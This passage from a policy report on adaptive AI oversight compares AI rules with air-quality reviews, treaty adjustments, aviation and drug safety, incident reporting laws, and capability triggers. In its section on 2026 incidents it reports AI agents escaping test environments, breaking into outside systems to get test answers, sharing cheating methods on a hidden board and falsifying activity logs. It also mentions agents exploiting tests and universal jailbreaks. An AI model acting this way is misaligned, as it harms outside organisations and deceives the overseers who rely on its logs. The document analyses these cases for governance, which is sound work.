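EPA also missed its deadline for designating the areas that fail the new standard. In July 2026 a federal judge in California gave it until 6 February 2027 (Inside Climate News, *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*). EPA began the process in October but said it did not believe the standard should be implemented (Jones 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*). In mid-November the standard was still in force and the Supreme Court petitions were pending. Legal duties have so far kept the standard in force despite EPA's opposition, but they have not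 yet led to any clean-up plans.

### Tightening a treaty without renegotiating it

International agreements are usually slower to change than national rules, because each country has to ratify an amendment before being bound by it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, addresses this by requiring its members to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes and their costs. Like EPA's committee, the panels start early, convening at least a year before each assessment.

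The members can then "adjust" the limits on any chemical that the treaty already controls. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. It needs no ratification and normally takes effect six months after formal notification. To control a new chemical, however, the members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

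The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. In 2007 they used the same procedure to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs. The treaty did not cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that warm the climate, so adding them required an amendment, which the members agreed to in Kigali in 2016.

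The members have to carry out the assessment, but they don't have to tighten any limits afterwards. Agreement was easier than it would be for AI because a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and governments could count production in tonnes. An AI treaty could copy the procedure only for something that governments had already agreed to limit and knew how to measure. In those cases it would be valuable, because countries could agree on a cautious first limit and change it when they learned more, without renegotiating the whole treaty.

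### Reviews of AI risk and who has to answer them

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest AI equivalent of EPA's science assessment. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and around 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate the experts who advise its writers. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers published two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Like EPA's 2022 supplement, these updates concentrated on what had changed.

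The report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to respond to it. Both features help governments that disagree about regulation support a common account of the evidence. But ministers can ignore the report if they find it inconvenient, whereas the EPA Administrator must publicly explain any departure from the committee's advice.

The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Every year the panel must produce a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The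 first was due at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, in July 2026. The panel presents its findings to that meeting, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but governments do not have to respond.

*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists several doubts about such panels. The UN's climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, whereas scientists agree much less about some AI risks. Researchers who study digital technology also often cannot get the data they need from companies. Politics could interfere, and a panel without decisive evidence might stir up disagreement instead of settling it. The problem of getting data fully applies to the UN's AI panel, which has no power to demand it. The panel's members are better protected from dismissal than those of EPA's committee,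 because no single government can remove them.

California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a yearly review. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department reports to the legislature, which does not have to act on the recommendations. The review covers only these definitions, so the department has no corresponding duty to assess whether the law requires the right things of the companies it covers.

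The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, which follows the technology, must amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when better algorithms achieve more with less computing. It does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

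This duty has no set date, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that appears to pose a concrete risk across the EU or to meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate the model or designate it as having systemic risk, but it doesn't have to.

California has therefore set a review date without giving an agency the power to act on the findings, while an EU agency has that power but no date. A law that combined the two would come much closer to the air-quality programme, especially if the agency also had to accept or reject its advisers' recommendations in writing. This duty suits an agency better than a legislature, because a court can order an agency to decide, whereas lawmakers can generally repeal any obligation they have placed on themselves. Developers would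 also benefit, because they could see the reasons for a change and challenge bad ones. The drawbacks are litigation and more competition over who sits on the advisory panel.

### How far a rule can fall behind

The right interval between reviews depends on how fast the facts change. If a capability doubles every *d* days and reviews take place every *T* days, the capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* between reviews. A rule can therefore be *T*/*d* doublings out of date just before the next review.

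The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete gives a value for *d*. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Progress has been faster since 2023. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gave METR's current estimate as a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

| Time between reviews | Doublings at 129 days each | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling takes 158 or 104 days |
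|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 14.2 | about 18,000 times | 3,000 to 190,000 times |
| One year | 2.8 | about 7 times | 5 to 11 times |
| Three months | 0.7 | about 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

If the trend continued for five years, an agent that can now complete a 16-hour task would be able to complete one that takes a person about 140 working years. The five-year figure is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long or how to test for such an ability. But a five-year review schedule, which was tight for air pollution, would give almost no protection against a capability that grows at this rate. Yearly reviews would remove most of the gap.

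This calculation assumes that rules change on the day of the review. If the findings take another *L* days to become law, the largest gap grows to (*T* + *L*)/*d*. In California, an ordinary law passed in response to a January report would take effect the following January. Just before the next update, the definition would rest on two-year-old evidence, and task lengths would have grown about 50-fold. With the same yearly review, a three-month wait like the EU's would limit the growth to about 12-fold, not counting the time officials need to draft the change. EPA's early revision of the particle standard took 33 months from announcement to final rule, long enough for task lengths to double nearly eight times. A legislature that funds more frequent reports without shortening the procedure that follows will benefit much less than the table suggests.

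The measurements are also less certain than the confidence interval suggests. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that on tasks of that length, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate because the agent had exploited the test. METR measures publicly available models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may come some time after a release or not at all. A developer's unreleased models may be more capable.

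An agent that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful, and a serious risk may appear suddenly when a model masters the last step of an attack. Rules also go out of date at different speeds. A duty to report serious incidents can remain sensible through many doublings of task length, while a list of dangerous abilities may need updating within months. So a small team could check the few fast-changing numbers every quarter, as the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Clean Air Act allows EPA to do with new studies, and leave the slower questions to a full review every year or two.

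Growth does less damage when people expect it. Legislators who know the trend can write it into a rule, for instance by setting a threshold that changes each year unless the overseer decides otherwise. The scheduled review would then have to check whether the trend had held and whether the rule still measured the right thing, as EPA's reviewers did when they switched from measuring smoke to measuring fine particles.

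## Investigating incidents and near misses

A scheduled review sets the date on which officials will re-examine a rule, but accidents can happen at any time. In aviation, the United States therefore keeps paid investigators ready before an accident occurs. McCray and colleagues counted this as planned adaptation because the government sets up the capacity to investigate in advance, even though it cannot plan when investigations will be needed.

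### The accident board

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly it. Once the aircraft is in service, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It keeps teams on call to travel to crash sites. They collect wreckage, recordings and maintenance records, usually with help from the FAA, the airline and the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best. The board's members then decide the probable cause without these parties and publish it, with recommendations to whoever can fix the problem.

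The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration, the department must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it rejects the recommendation. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over its wording.

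Until 1975 the board was part of the Department of Transportation. Congress separated them because of a fault in the DC-10, a wide-body airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, but the pilots landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for an informal understanding with the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. As McCray and colleagues recount, critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had all resisted the board's recommendations.

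The investigators had understood the Ontario accident correctly, so better analysis would not have prevented the Paris crash. Independence allowed the board to criticise the FAA in public without answering to the FAA's parent department, but it didn't give the board the power to order a repair.

According to a congressional report cited by McCray and colleagues, the board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have implemented more than 80% of them. A board could reach that percentage by recommending only easy changes, and the percentage counts a new warning label the same as a redesigned door. The board's record is still far better than that of the road-safety agency whose staff could not name a rule that its own studies had changed.

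### Near misses and immunity

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. The board examines some of these, but most are known only to the people involved. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA's.

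The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the scheme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns, and send warnings to the FAA and the industry.

Pilots also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

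Immunity matters because the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it. The FAA gives up penalties that it could seldom have imposed anyway and learns about hazards in return. The conditions make it harder for a reckless pilot to escape punishment by reporting every flight. Voluntary reports cannot show how common an error is, though, because some pilots file them much more readily than others.

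### Drugs after approval

Medicines regulators have a harder problem than crash investigators. Before approval, a company tests a drug on a fairly small group of fairly healthy adults. Far more people then take it, many of them older or sicker, and doctors may prescribe it for conditions in which nobody has tested it. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied mainly on reports of suspected side effects to learn how approved drugs affected patients.

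Doctors file too few of these reports. As McCray and colleagues explain, a busy doctor has to suspect the drug on evidence from a few patients, doubt their own choice of treatment, and then make the effort to write to the FDA. The reports also contained little information about how well a drug worked in ordinary use.

The painkiller Vioxx showed how much such a system can miss. Merck began selling it in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found that it increased heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. Heart attacks are common among older people, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to blame a painkiller. Detecting the increase required comparing large groups of people who did and did not take the drug.

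In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, made 25 proposals for reform. The main one was a review of everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. The FDA office that approves drugs had led such work until then, and it had an obvious interest in finding its approvals sound. The Institute wanted a stronger safety office to share authority over decisions after approval. It also proposed a public-private partnership to pay for the missing studies, which could have drawn manufacturers into funding the evidence on their own drugs.

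Congress adopted part of this in 2007. It gave the FDA power to order new studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system for searching medical and insurance records, with a target of 100 million patients by 2012. The FDA built the system and named it Sentinel. Instead of the full five-year review, Congress required a summary of reported side effects 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. Congress did not give the safety office equal authority. Sentinel was the most important change, because it lets officials look for harm without waiting for a doctor to suspect it.

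### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done this. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, although nobody had instructed them to.

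Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, but the company was slow to understand what its models were doing. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that for weeks staff did not notice a hidden message board where the models shared ways to cheat. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

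OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were offline. Anthropic informed the contractor and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Meta soon disclosed incidents of its own.

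The companies made these disclosures voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the incidents triggered California's frontier AI law, SB 53. On 10 August an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

METR and another non-profit research group, Redwood Research, examined the OpenAI case at the company's invitation and published their findings in late August. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found the message board, around 700 had joined the attack, and some had falsified parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response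 had worked.

Their report therefore covers the agents' behaviour much better than the company's. It is as if air crash investigators could study the door but not ask why nobody had repaired it after the Ontario incident. OpenAI still deserves some credit for giving its investigators access, which it had no duty to do. A public investigator would need a legal right to see the full record and interview staff.

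### What developers have to report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets detailed deadlines for the companies that sign it.

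| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law |
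| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| What officials publish | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Annual reports | No routine publication of individual reports |

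New York's three-day deadline is much shorter than California's, but it starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company that takes a month to decide would therefore have a month and three days to report. The report can be short. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's office could ask for more because, unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, it can write detailed regulations. It may also accept a federal standard in place of the state's, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

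California collects some information before an incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can report incidents too, though officials have to review only the developers' reports. The state may share incident reports with other authorities.

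The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that its detailed instructions for those systems do not cover general-purpose models. The two sets of deadlines are easy to confuse because both include a 15-day limit.

The American definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. "Catastrophic" harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the OpenAI case met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence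 of falsified logs came out a month later, after California's official had said the case fell below the threshold. If an office receives a report only once somebody has established deception, it will often be too late for the office to help investigate.

California lawmakers had considered a broader duty, but they amended SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The amendment therefore excluded some near misses.

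The Office of Emergency Services says, reasonably, that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and large companies have many. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or vague duties can discourage reporting or give officials too much poor data. They propose a system for AI that borrows from medicine and transport. Reporting would at first be compulsory only for severe, narrowly defined events. A voluntary channel would take reports of lesser harms, including from businesses and individuals who use AI.

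Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, including unexpected abilities and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a law requires reports only after mass casualties, officials will already have learned of the incident from the news. Since the required reports are brief, a broader duty would add little work, and developers could include less urgent cases in a periodic report.

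The two proposals are more compatible than they first appear. An office could be flooded with reports if every business that uses a chatbot had to report its faults. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an office could easily read a page from each of them every time a model left its test environment. OpenAI itself now wants California to strengthen the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the state must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential.

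A wider duty would make the question of immunity more pressing. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case, California's attorney general announced an investigation. The investigation may well be justified, since an outside company suffered a real intrusion, but another developer could conclude that it is safer not to search its old logs. Anthropic's three cases might never have come to light without such a search. A law could copy the aviation bargain by waiving fines for near misses that developers report promptly, while keeping developers liable for any harm to others. For a similar reason, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports.

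NASA's scheme protects individual pilots, but a developer's lawyers would decide what the company reports, so staff need their own way to report incidents. According to Fisher Phillips, SB 53 protects employees who assess AI risks from retaliation for raising safety concerns and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. These protections help an engineer who wants to report the company's negligence more than one who is reluctant to admit connecting a test machine to the internet by mistake.

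### Crashes and AI failures

AI failures are much easier to overlook than airliner crashes. Anthropic found the April incident in July, and a shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, because the reporting period cannot start until somebody notices the incident. The Vioxx case is a closer precedent than a plane crash, and the remedy is similar. Developers could be required to search their test records at regular intervals, as the FDA now searches medical records. Anthropic's review shows that this is feasible on a large scale. Searching customers' conversations in the same way would raise privacy problems that searching test records mostly avoids.

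Investigators also need evidence that lasts. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a developing incident are often scattered, and that systems may overwrite them before the company knows anything is wrong. Companies that sign the EU code therefore agree to track and document relevant information in advance. Because some agents have falsified their logs, developers would also have to store a copy where the model cannot reach it.

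The EU's rules for high-risk systems also forbid a company from altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation of causes before telling the authorities, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A developer that retrains a model to stop a fault may destroy the evidence of why it occurred, but the incident reporting that New York will require has no equivalent rule. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took the unreleased model out of use but kept an encrypted copy.

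Investigators with such a copy can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, which crash investigators cannot do. One of Anthropic's incidents occurred in four separate runs of one test, which gave its staff four records to compare. Reruns have limits, because a model's behaviour is partly random and it may detect that it is being tested, but they can still show whether a failure is one-off or recurring.

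Lessons from AI incidents may not last as long as lessons from aviation accidents. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so one fix can protect thousands of later flights, while developers replace a frontier model within months. In Anthropic's cases, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest one stopped. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better. Findings about developers' own practices are likely to remain useful for longer. For example, both developers had trusted a test environment to be isolated without watching closely enough for a breach.

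The most serious objection is that an AI accident could be so large that nobody gets to apply the lesson. Aviation became safer over decades of crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. An overseer of frontier AI cannot plan to learn from a catastrophe, so it has to learn from smaller events. The 2026 cases did limited harm, and both companies tightened their controls in response. If OpenAI had told its rivals about the irregular activity in May, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner, just as a warning from United might have saved the TWA flight. Gailmard and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House recommended a centre where companies could share information on AI security threats, which would be a natural place for such warnings.

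This reply holds only if a catastrophe has smaller precursors that people recognise. An agent clumsily breaking into the wrong company would be one. But there might be no such precursor if a model gives a single user working instructions for a biological weapon, or behaves well until it can do serious damage. For those dangers, an overseer needs to test what a model can do before anyone is harmed.

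## Measuring models and setting triggers

To find dangers before they cause incidents, an overseer needs things to measure. It can track how much computing went into a model, how the model scores on tests, how well its safeguards hold, how much developers rely on AI in their own research, and how people misuse AI. All of these measures go out of date, though for different reasons.

### What an overseer can track

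Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. An overseer can learn it early, because developers plan large training runs in advance. But it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep building more capable models with the same number of operations.

Test scores measure ability more directly, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that they can still mislead. Questions from public sources leak into training data, and results depend on the software that testers put around the model. Real research also has vaguer goals and longer projects than a test can reproduce. Eventually a test saturates, meaning that models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own tests of hacking ability.

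*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model then scored 8%. By early 2026 leading models had passed 50%, though they could use tools, so their scores may not be strictly comparable with the first. Still, a regulator who set a trigger at 50% in early 2025 would have thought it was a long way off, and models passed it in about a year.

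Safeguard strength is the effort it takes to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). That is progress, but several hours of work will not deter a determined group. The figure also becomes obsolete once somebody publishes a faster technique, even if the model has not changed. If people can download a model, they can remove its built-in safeguards by training it further (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

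AI developers' own use of AI matters because it could speed up progress while leaving fewer people who understand the work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this use, including how researchers spend their time, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how often a system tries to subvert the research it is doing. Some developers have begun to publish figures. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research staff's agents did less work than the humans until June 2026, but by mid-August they did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. In November the company reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the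 systems that run models.

OpenAI cautions that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret. As agents take over the easier tasks, the pace of research depends increasingly on the tasks they cannot do. An overseer who tracked only code would therefore overestimate progress and have to keep finding the new bottleneck.

Real-world misuse is the measure closest to actual harm, but it is also the last to become available. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that people already use AI for scams, fraud and some cyberattacks, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of this misuse are limited. News reports can provide an early signal, but coverage also rises and falls with public interest, so fewer stories about AI fraud might only reflect declining interest.

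### From a measurement to a trigger

Measurements reduce risk only if someone acts on them. A trigger is a measured value or event that requires a stated response. A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a required response and a named person who must carry it out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes choosing a threshold as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what anyone can measure.

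OpenAI used a trigger of this kind in August 2026. The indicator was the hacking ability of a new model, Astra, and the threshold was the "critical" level in the company's own safety policy. On 7 August preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached that level, so the company required staff to run it only in research environments with higher security. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59% over the next week. Researchers moved to other models, and the extra use of those models offset about 85% of the fall. The trigger limited use of the model that had caused concern without much disrupting the rest of the research, but it would not have worked as a way to slow the company down. OpenAI wrote the rule, judged the evidence and carried out the response itself.

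Most published measurements lack one or more of these parts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level of automation at which it would limit its research. Such a level is hard to choose. In a survey of 25 AI researchers cited in the paper, one objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Bodkin and colleagues suggest replacing the number with an audit. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop work on it, and on any release that depended on it, until they could. The threshold would then be a judgement about whether people understand the research, which is harder to automate but depends heavily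 on how demanding the auditor is.

A threshold also needs a matching response. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) pairs each risk indicator with a target for safeguards, and includes indicators from outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses this pairing as a criterion for grading developers' safety policies. Someone must also be responsible for carrying out the response, as the failure to repair the DC-10's cargo door showed.

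Triggers can also discourage testing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that if legal duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A law that relies on test results therefore needs a separate duty to run the tests, and should treat a poorly tested model as riskier than a well-tested one.

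### An early-warning system modelled on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026), a paper presented in July, proposes a whole system of triggers that includes this last feature. After the 2008 financial crisis, an international agreement called Basel III required banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. It also let supervisors raise the requirement when lending was booming, because many banks can get into trouble at once even if each looks sound by itself. Mehta wants something similar for the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and least regulated.

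The system has two layers. In the first, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a standing group for that type of danger, such as cyberattacks or the theft of models. Each group agrees on its first steps in advance, such as disconnecting a system from the network. The coordinator can also notice patterns that no single company would see, such as the same jailbreak working on two developers' models.

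The second layer sets safety requirements for each model from three scores:

- Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals *C* × *A* × *R*, where *C* is training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry.
- Cumulative red-team hours are the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find flaws. Each tester's hours count for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access to the model.
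- The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

Mehta works through an invented example, an agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large developer. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
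| Red-team hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 | At least 1,000 for the top tier |
| Robustness | Results of a standing set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for the top tier |

The best estimates of the agent's autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which would keep it out of the top tier. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the calculation uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, which leads to stricter treatment. The agent loses most of its network access and may not write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit is complete. The developer may not give it new users or tools, and outsiders must evaluate it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

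The red-team score gives developers a reason to let outsiders test their models. The 1,200 hours worked by the developer's own team count as only 360, because the team's weight for independence is 0.3. This leaves the model 412 weighted hours short of the minimum. A national testing institute could make up the difference in 412 hours with full access, or 1,030 with the restricted access in the example. The developer's own team would need nearly 1,400 more hours.

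Developers whose failure would damage the whole industry would form a separate top tier, with stricter requirements for everything they do, while small projects would face very little paperwork. The coordinator would tighten or relax the requirements, guided by an index of how fast the industry's capabilities are growing. It could depart from the index but would have to explain why in public. A single alarming test result could also trigger tighter controls on a model immediately.

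Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail and considers gaming of the scores the most important. Banks learned to choose assumptions that made their assets look safer, and regulators eventually limited how far a bank's own risk estimate could fall below a standard one. For AI, Mehta would use standard tables for autonomy and reach, publish the developer's figures next to the standard ones, and let auditors check both. A government could also use the reports to spy on developers or punish those out of favour, so Mehta would restrict by law what officials may do with the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. The other five risks are regulatory capture, compliance costs that only large firms can afford, countries that stay outside the system, research that moves underground, and developers who race to get ahead of stricter rules.

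Another problem with the compute-at-risk formula is that it scores autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so the scores would stay the same if every developer made its agents twice as autonomous. The system is supposed to detect this kind of shared build-up, but the coordinator would have to rely on test results to notice it. The formula also gives a low score to an isolated model. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a supposedly closed environment, so their reach would have looked minimal until they got out. Mehta sets a small minimum for the reach of capable models, but it seems too low after that case.

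Mehta also accepts that the comparison with banks is imperfect. Developers have no balance sheet of capabilities for accountants to check, and no market continuously reprices their risk. Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread. The American agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators cannot require incident reports. A voluntary trial could still show whether different evaluators give the same model similar scores. The tiers would mean little if the scores varied widely between evaluators.

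### False alarms

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the safe ones will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

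Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so the test flags more safe models than dangerous ones, even though it wrongly flags only a small share of the safe models and catches most of the dangerous ones.

If a flag led automatically to a ban, the regulator would ban 95 safe models to stop 45 dangerous ones, and five dangerous models would still reach the public. Banning all 140 would still be better than doing nothing if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as banning a safe one (95 divided by 45). That condition is easy to meet when the danger is a pandemic.

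Closer inspection is usually a better automatic response than either. Suppose the flagged models have to wait while inspectors apply a second test that is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 10 of the 95 safe ones. The regulator would then ban about 50 models, about four-fifths of them rightly. This would delay 95 safe models and release four or five dangerous ones that an automatic ban would have stopped. Inspectors can reduce the number of dangerous models released by making the closer inspection more thorough than the first test.

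An automatic ban becomes easier to defend as dangerous models become more common. If half of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 500 models, 450 of them correctly. An overseer does not know the true proportion but can estimate it from past inspections and adjust the response.

### When the test becomes the target

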